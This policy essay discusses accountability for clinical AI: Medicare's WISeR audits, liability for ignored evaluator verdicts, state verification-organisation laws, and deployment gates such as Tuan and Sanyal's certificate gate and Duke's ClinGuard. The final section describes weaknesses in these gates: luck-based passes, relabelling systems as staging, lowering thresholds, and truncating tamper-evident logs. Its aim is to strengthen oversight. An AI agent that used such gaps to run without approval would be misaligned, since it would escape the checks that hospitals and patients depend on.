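Medicare's WISeR pilot shows that a determined buyer can find problems with its suppliers' work. Since January 2026, six companies have used AI to review requests for certain treatments in six states before Medicare agrees to pay. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six, Nonalgorithmic reports, based on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The demands concerned late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and an online portal that was not ready at launch.

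In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). Software that sends doubtful cases to a person may be working as intended, so this is not quite an error rate. Medicare has this information only because it required human review and kept the results.

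The pilot also shows the limits of relying on a buyer. Medicare pays the companies partly from the money that denials save, so they can earn more by making the wrongful denials that Medicare has to look for. Medicare did not announce the compliance demands, and the public learned of them through litigation. A private hospital's dealings with a developer would probably stay confidential, because public records laws generally don't apply to private hospitals.

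### Liability after a failing verdict

A patient injured after a hospital ignored a failing verdict could sue for negligence. In the United States, the patient would have to prove that the hospital failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The verdict would mostly help to prove the lack of reasonable care. A dated letter from the evaluator shows that the hospital knew of a problem, and a jury may think that a reasonable hospital would have investigated. State laws often keep a hospital's own quality reviews out of court, but they are less likely to protect an outside evaluator's letter.

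Causation is much harder to prove, because even a good alert misses some patients. Suppose a developer promised an alert that catches 60% of sepsis cases, and an evaluator finds that it catches 33%. Out of 100 patients with sepsis, the actual alert misses 67, and the promised one would have missed 40. If the promised alert would also have caught everyone the actual one did, it would have caught 27 of the 67 missed patients, or 40%. American courts normally ask whether the failure more likely than not caused the injury, so an average missed patient would lose. If the developer had promised 80%, the share would be 47 of 67, or 70%, and the same patient might win. Some states also let patients claim for a lost chance of recovery, which would make the 60% example easier to win. In all of these cases, the patient still has to show that earlier treatment would have helped.

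Few such cases exist. In a 2024 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha found 51 court decisions on physical injuries linked to software, including software without AI. Developers can still face claims. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a family's claim that the design of an ordering screen had delayed a patient's monitoring after surgery.

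The European Union is about to make claims against developers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. Three features make an outside verdict more useful:

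- If the patient has a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. A test showing that an alert falls well below its claimed accuracy could help establish this.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely.

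The developer can try to rebut each presumption, and might well use the same arithmetic about patients whom a better alert would also have missed.

A hospital that only uses a commercial alert is not liable under the directive. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled the same way under the previous directive in 2011, in the case of a patient burned by a French hospital's heated mattress, but it allowed member states to impose strict liability on hospitals under their own laws. In 2001, the court had treated a Danish hospital as a producer because the hospital had made the defective fluid used to prepare a kidney for transplant. The new directive confirms that an organisation that makes a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A hospital that builds its own sepsis alert therefore faces strict liability, even though no notified body checks the alert.

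In 2025 the Commission withdrew a companion proposal on fault-based claims involving AI, so a claim against a hospital that ignored a verdict about a purchased alert depends on national law. In Europe and the United States, liability adds to the expected cost of keeping a bad alert, but a court normally won't hear about the alert until it has harmed somebody, and a settlement can keep the evidence private.

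### Licensed verification organisations

All of these routes would work better if the law recognised some evaluators in advance. Several American states are now creating that status for independent verification organisations, which are licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets stated criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) compares the laws and proposals.

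| Measure | Status | Must anyone obtain an evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No; the state will designate qualified organisations |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No; a pilot with up to five organisations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large developers of frontier AI, yearly from 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | No; the state will study the idea |
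| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No; a voluntary licence |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, very large developers of frontier AI, twice a year |

The two measures that require an evaluation concern catastrophic risks from the most advanced general-purpose models, so neither would apply to a sepsis alert. Connecticut's pilot is the most relevant to hospitals, because it assesses AI systems against standards that the state sets. It gives verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which rewards developers for passing but does not require them to act if they fail.

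Kalkar and colleagues think this focus on frontier developers is a mistake, and that the organisations should also test AI where people use it. They would tie each finding to a particular version, purpose and setting, so a pass at Michigan would not automatically carry over to Emory, and an update would require a new review. The sepsis results support that caution, but separate evaluations would be expensive. An alert used at 200 hospitals could need 200 of them, and more after every major update.

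Much of their design aims to keep the evaluated company from controlling the result. Companies would pay into a common fund, and an administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing stages of the work, whatever it found. Their cautionary example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go to a rival if they disliked the rating. The same criticism applies to Europe's notified bodies, which developers choose and pay, although a developer must disclose an earlier refusal.

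An arbitrator would settle disputes about access to information, and evaluators could return a finding of "insufficient evidence", so a company could not pass by withholding data. After an unfavourable finding, the company could correct the system and have it retested, or take a technical dispute to a second group of evaluators.

Their first principle is that findings are "evidence, not verdicts". The evaluator reports whether the system meets the requirements, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what follows. This is well justified, because a body that both tested systems and ordered them switched off would hold a lot of unchecked power. But it means licensing would settle who counts as an evaluator, and another law or contract would still be needed to oblige a hospital to act.

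The proposal also comes from people with an interest in the market it describes. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two also work at Humane Intelligence, a company in the same field. They acknowledge that most of the institutions in their plan do not exist yet. California's designation scheme, for example, need not start until 2028.

### Software that blocks a system without a passing verdict

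A hospital's computers could enforce a verdict directly by refusing to run any clinical AI that lacked a current pass. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, published a design for such a gate. It is meant for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, in fields such as banking, insurance and health care. The agent goes through a set of test scenarios, and another AI model judges each response. The share of scenarios passed determines what happens next:

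| Scenarios passed | Verdict | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Approved | Lets the agent run |
| 80% to just under 95% | Conditional | Waits for an authorised person to approve it |
| Under 80% | Rejected | Blocks the agent |

A signed certificate ties the verdict to one version of the agent, so any change to the code or the model invalidates the certificate. The certificate also expires. Installed software normally keeps running unless someone turns it off. A gate that required a valid certificate would reverse that default, because an alert would stop when its certificate expired, even if nobody at the hospital did anything.

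The result of applying these thresholds depends on how many scenarios there are. Each test set in the researchers' own study had 30, so an agent would need 29 passes for approval. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% belongs in the middle category, but if the scenarios are independent of one another, it will pass 29 or more by luck about 18% of the time and then run without anyone checking it. The gate has no confidence interval like the one Bellibatlu and colleagues use to label a result inconclusive.

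The scenarios may also test the wrong things. Tuan and Sanyal propose that a certificate should require scenarios covering at least 95% of the applicable regulations. In their study, scenarios written with their preferred method covered 48.3% and detected 40% of the planted faults when they ran the faulty agents. The gate is still only a design. For a sepsis alert, a hospital would have to replace the scenarios with a measure of accuracy on real patients.

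In the middle category, the design leaves the decision to a "human operator" with the highest level of authorisation, who presumably works for the organisation that wants to use the agent. There is no official override for a rejected agent. But the gate operates only in production and skips systems marked as development or staging. Somebody who controls the settings could get around a rejection by relabelling the system or lowering the 80% threshold.

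*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design from Duke University that has some protection against this. The software checks every action an AI assistant proposes, such as sending a referral, and then approves it, returns it for revision, blocks it or passes it to a member of staff. The hospital sets the thresholds, but the software rejects any setting outside declared ranges. It records each decision in a log that reveals later edits. Wu and colleagues admit that a person with enough access could still cut off or replace the log, and they have not used the system in live care.

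Removing the override would be dangerous. A gate could block an urgent correction because the new version had no certificate yet, or switch off an alert during a night shift when the ward had no other way of screening patients. Hospitals allow nurses to override medicine cabinets because a patient may need a drug before the pharmacy has checked the order. The death at Vanderbilt shows the risk of allowing this, but patients would also die if nobody could open a cabinet in an emergency.

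A safer arrangement would let the hospital override the gate for a few days if a named doctor gave a written reason and the software automatically sent the evaluator a copy. Somebody outside the hospital would have to approve any extension. Practice Fusion's settlement gave an outside organisation that kind of veto over sponsored alerts. For ordinary clinical AI, a legislator, a regulator or the hospital itself would first have to agree to give up the final decision.
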